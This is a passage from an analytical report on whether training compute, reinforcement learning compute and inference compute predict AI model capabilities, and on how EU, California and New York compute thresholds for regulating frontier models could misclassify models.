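Ord's estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, so he had to infer the scale from the spacing. His evidence on inference compute also covers Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the ARC-AGI puzzles, but his reinforcement learning curves come only from OpenAI's models on AIME. A better training recipe can also reduce the compute needed, as the precision fix in Khatri and colleagues' experiments shows. Ord wrote in October 2025 that developers might have one more cheap tenfold increase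 in reinforcement learning compute left after GPT-5. A year later the top ECI score was still rising at the faster rate, though this may have required larger training runs or longer answers.

### When reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining

Scaling up reinforcement learning takes little extra compute only while it is a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examined how long that could last. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which summarizes the analysis, OpenAI used ten times as much compute on o3's reasoning training as on o1's four months earlier. Reasoning training typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP at the time, compared with over 10²⁶ for the largest training runs.

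Epoch AI expected that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with total training compute as soon as 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI named other possible limits, including a shortage of good training problems and the labour of designing rewards.

Grok 4 may have been an early case of a model using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which is how Ord reads a chart from its July 2025 launch. If its pretraining matched Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would be 7 × 10²⁶. That is somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ but well within that estimate's margin of error.

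Outsiders have trouble measuring the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, even for open models. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental version of R1, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as pretraining the base model, while Khatri and colleagues estimate 3.75%.

### Inference compute as a second input

A reasoning model can get different scores from the same training, depending on how long it thinks. The S-curve from the first section then needs another term:

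log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + d × log₁₀(inference compute per answer)

Ord's figures imply that d is about 1.4 and b about 2.1 on contest mathematics. At those values, a model that scores 20% with short answers would score 50% with ten times as much inference compute and 80% with a hundred times as much. To reach 80% with short answers, the developer would need about 21 times as much pretraining compute. A curve based on training compute predicts the same score for the model at all three levels of inference compute.

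The two terms also depend on each other. A model benefits from thinking longer only if it has learned how during training. Ord argues that most of o1's gain came from being able to use chains of thought about 30 times longer.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average inference compute that 19 open models used per question on five mathematics and science benchmarks, based on each model's design and the length of its answers. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute and then flattened. On the easier benchmarks, GSM8K and a 500-problem selection from MATH, it flattened below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, about what a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write 70,000 tokens. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, it flattened at much higher compute.

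Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less inference compute. For instance, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 4,000 uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ (counting two operations per parameter for each token and leaving out the extra compute for attention over long texts). Prucs and colleagues also entered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss separately for its low, medium and high reasoning settings, because one training run produced three levels of accuracy and inference compute.

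Extra thinking doesn't entirely replace scale, because its gains flatten and a small model reaches a limit on hard problems. Almost all the models also used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found the same limit from the other side. They gave five sizes of one reasoning model family, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. Accuracy fell exponentially with the length of the list:

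accuracy above the floor ∝ exp(−length / ν)

For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. On a list of 200 numbers, the exponential factor is 0.05% for the smallest and 58% for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. But larger models didn't need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer, so each answer took more compute in proportion to their size. As Laber and colleagues point out, the developer or user pays for this compute on every question, while training is paid for once.

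Epoch AI calculates the ECI from each model's best result across settings, which partly hides how much scores depend on the amount of reasoning. A model's ECI score therefore reflects the most reasoning it was allowed in testing, and part of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from using more compute at inference.

### A lasting break or a one-off shift

On the one-off view, developers found a neglected way to use compute, raised it from almost nothing to a normal share, and got a jump in scores that they can't repeat. Total compute should predict scores again once the share settles. Ord's exchange rate supports part of this. Here is how five models with the same total of 10²⁶ FLOP would compare if they differed only in how the developer divided it:

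| Share spent on reinforcement learning | ECI points below the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 6.2 |

The split hardly matters between 10% and 50%, so total training compute would be a decent predictor among models trained this way. But moving from 1% to a sensible share adds only about 3 points, and reasoning models in 2025 were 8 to 10 points above the older trend line. Much of the remaining gap probably came from longer answers and the training method itself, which counts of training compute don't include.

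The continued rise of 14 points a year fits both the view that the break is lasting and the view that it was a one-off. If the top models' compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 9 points per tenfold increase adds 6.3 points a year, and better methods add 7, for a total of about 13. The non-reasoning models improved more slowly partly because most of them used little more compute than GPT-4. GPT-5 doesn't fit the one-off view, because it reached the score predicted by the faster rate with less compute than GPT-4.5, Grok 3 or Grok 4. Astra, OpenAI's largest run so far, fits either view.

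The case for a lasting break is stronger for inference compute, because it can grow independently of the size of the training run. A developer can raise a finished model's scores by letting it reason for longer, until accuracy flattens, though the next round of training may change where that happens. The reinforcement learning curves published so far also depend on the training recipe, the pretrained model and the subject.

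A developer can account for all this by recording pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately and fitting the relation between compute and scores to its own runs. Outsiders would need the same three numbers for about a dozen large reasoning models, and for 2026 models they don't even have the total.

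## What does a legal compute threshold need from the prediction?

A legal threshold has to classify most models correctly, early enough for a regulator to act, but it doesn't need an accurate score for each model. Prediction errors therefore matter most for models near the threshold. In the EU, those are now mid-sized models, not the largest ones.

### The thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. That threshold was unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks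 and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The provider can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them from scaling analyses, to show that its model isn't among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and safety measures don't count as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the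 size of the dataset and, again, training compute.

California and New York set a threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under both laws, a model above the threshold counts as a frontier model even if its capabilities are unremarkable. Both states reserve the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the threshold still have to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

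### What each law counts

The EU generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The two states name only the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | yes | yes |
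| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes | not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no | not mentioned |
| Training a "teacher" model that a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation) | no | not mentioned |
| Training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | no | not mentioned |
| Safety evaluations and exploratory research | no | not mentioned |

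Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for generating private training text and 10²⁴ for reward models. The EU total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer had used publicly available synthetic text instead, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The total excludes the compute for reward models, and it would also exclude the compute for training a teacher model, even if that were 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

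The EU lets providers estimate compute to within 30%. Within model families, ECI rises 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a 30% error in compute changes the predicted score by about one point. Outsiders' estimates can be off by a factor of 10, which changes it by 9 points in either direction. A regulator with the provider's own figures therefore has much less measurement error than the researchers whose fits appear in this report.

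(The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 text. If that is a revision and not a slip, some of these counting rules may have changed.)

### Predicting a score and sorting models

Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities. A predictor can estimate models' scores poorly and still be good at sorting them above or below a cutoff. In this invented example, regulators want to examine every model with an ECI above 140, and a curve fitted to older models predicts 140 at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. The last two columns show two possible sets of results for the same six models.

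| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI, case A | Actual ECI, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 120 | 105 | 121 |
| 10²⁴ | 130 | 118 | 129 |
| 10^24.8 | 138 | 132 | 142 |
| 10^25.2 | 142 | 155 | 138 |
| 10²⁶ | 150 | 166 | 151 |
| 10²⁷ | 160 | 175 | 159 |

In case A the RMSE is 13 points, which is very high, but a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP classifies all six models correctly. In case B the RMSE is only 2.4 points, but the threshold misses one capable model and includes one that regulators didn't need to examine. Both of these models are close to the threshold, where an error of 4 points is enough to put a model on the wrong side.

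The chance that a threshold misclassifies a model depends on how far the model's compute is from the threshold and how much models scatter around the curve. The next table shows the chance that a model below the threshold is still capable enough to deserve scrutiny. It assumes that predicted capability rises by 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that errors are normally distributed, and that the threshold is set at the compute where the curve predicts the capability regulators care about. The two values for scatter are roughly the typical errors found earlier for the eleven models of 2023 and the twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

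| Model's compute relative to the threshold | Scatter of 3 points | Scatter of 8.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| a third | 8% | 31% |
| a tenth | 0.1% | 15% |
| a hundredth | almost 0 | 2% |

Large prediction errors at the top of the compute range matter little for the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 50 times that much compute, so its legal status is the same whether a curve predicts a score of 140 or 155. Errors near the threshold do matter, and the equal-compute comparisons showed that they can be large there too. For the American threshold, the errors that matter are those among frontier models, for which there is little data.

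### The two mistakes

If a capable model is below the threshold, nobody has to notify the Commission or assess the model's risks unless the Commission designates it. California's act has no such fallback. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models that don't meet the compute threshold. Legislators do acknowledge in the act that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require more legislation.

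When a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer spends time and money complying, and the regulator has to give the model some of its attention. In the EU, the provider can try to rebut the presumption, and in the two states, the revenue test exempts small companies from most of the work.

If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower than the compute at which the curve predicts the dangerous level. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Examining a model is worthwhile whenever the chance that it has reached the dangerous level exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. That lowers a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ if the scatter is 3 points, and to about 5 × 10²³ if it is 8.7 points. A threshold can still be useful when prediction is worse, but regulators have to examine many more models to keep the same balance of mistakes.

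### How a fixed number goes out of date

If regulators care about a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, more models that reach it will fall below the compute threshold over time. The central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, so a level that took 10²⁵ FLOP in one year takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after. Post-training that uses little compute added a sudden jump on top of the earlier trend. For example, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the EU threshold, but it scores about as well as GPT-5, which is probably below the American threshold.

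The EU's definition compares each model with the most advanced ones rather than with a fixed level, and the European Commission expects the bar to rise. By that standard, false alarms also increase. Better methods raise the score of new models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by about 7 ECI points a year, but the best score rises by 14, so new models at the threshold fall another 7 points behind the leader each year. The same threshold can therefore be too high to catch every model above a fixed capability level and too low to single out the most advanced models.

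A second EU rule is even more likely to miss improvements from post-training that uses little compute. A company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). An outside company that improved an open model with as little compute as OpenAI probably used to make o1 would be well below that threshold.

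### Is compute still a useful filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. On this view, the threshold is a first filter, and later scrutiny determines how risky a model is. The prediction then only needs to sort models well by capability, and its errors are tolerable as long as the later checks are good.

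A later study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. It is an outside study, not the Commission's position, and Heim is one of its four authors. They recommend using compute to identify the top 10 to 20 models, because tracking a specific capability level becomes harder as methods improve. Compute also has practical advantages over benchmark scores, because a developer can estimate it before training, a cloud provider can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets, and it singles out the companies with the most money. But Erben and colleagues also find that synthetic data, longer reasoning and training that relies heavily on generating answers have weakened the link between pretraining compute and capabilities. They add that their recommendations would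 probably have been different a year earlier.

Critics doubt that compute is a stable enough proxy for law. The think tank CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models, and may not reliably capture the level of risk. The first objection applies even if compute predicts capabilities well, since a developer could choose a training method because the law doesn't count its compute. The second is stronger if the law relies on the threshold alone, without evaluating the models that cross it, because every model the threshold misclassifies is then regulated wrongly.

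In a joint 2025 article, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI identify three faults in compute-based rules:

1. Some kinds of compute raise capabilities far more than others, as reinforcement learning did for o1.
2. Compute that developers spend outside the usual stages often goes uncounted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.
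3. A deployed model's abilities also depend on its tools and on how much it can reason. The product Claude Code makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer without any more training.

They still see a use for compute thresholds, because developers can roughly allocate compute in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the biggest spenders. They suggest that a threshold could be used to choose models for scrutiny rather than to predict their exact capabilities. They warn that compute could become a worse proxy even for choosing models, and GPT-5's lead over larger models supports that worry.

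### What each remedy would fix

Updating the threshold corrects for the average effect of better methods, which shifts the whole curve of capability against compute. It can't correct for scatter between developers with different methods. Updating also requires knowing how far the curve has moved, which is very uncertain. The regulator would have to lower the threshold each year to track a fixed capability level, but raise it each year to cover only the top 10 to 20 models.

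The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex made reviewing the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year and gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk. That order leaves the EU relying more on compute for now. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favor keeping some form of compute threshold.

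The Commission is better placed than outside researchers to estimate the shift. Providers have to report their compute to two significant figures, so the Commission should have numbers for 2026 models that Epoch AI lacks. However, its sample excludes models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because they don't trigger the notification. To measure how many capable models the threshold misses, the Commission would also need compute figures and test scores for models just below it.

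Counting more kinds of compute fixes errors caused by inputs that the threshold leaves out. For example, if a student model is trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to imitate a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, adding the teacher's compute moves the student from below both thresholds to above both. But the same rule would put every small model distilled from that teacher above both thresholds, including one that runs on a phone, so the law would cover many more harmless models. A broader count would also still treat every operation as equally useful. Weighting each kind of compute by its usefulness would require reliable estimates of how much each is worth, and the published estimates are too rough for that.

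Capability tests avoid the prediction problem by measuring the model directly. They capture gains from better methods and from post-training that uses little compute. If testers allow long reasoning and good tools, they also capture the abilities that come with deployment. However, nobody can test a model before it exists. Tests also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum, and a model that testers didn't push hard enough will look safer than it is. Tests work best on models already above the compute threshold, where a low score can support a provider's rebuttal. To catch capable models below the threshold, regulators would have to test those too. For example, they could require a short set of tests for every model above 10²⁴ FLOP and apply full obligations only to models that do well.

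Regulating developers instead of models removes the need to predict each model's score. It would work even when one company's smaller model beats another's largest, or when a model's compute is secret. The American revenue tests, however, apply in addition to the compute threshold. New York originally defined a large developer by compute, and an amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore outside both laws, however capable its models are. Using revenue or research spending as an alternative trigger would catch that company, but it would still miss a small one that distilled a strong model cheaply.
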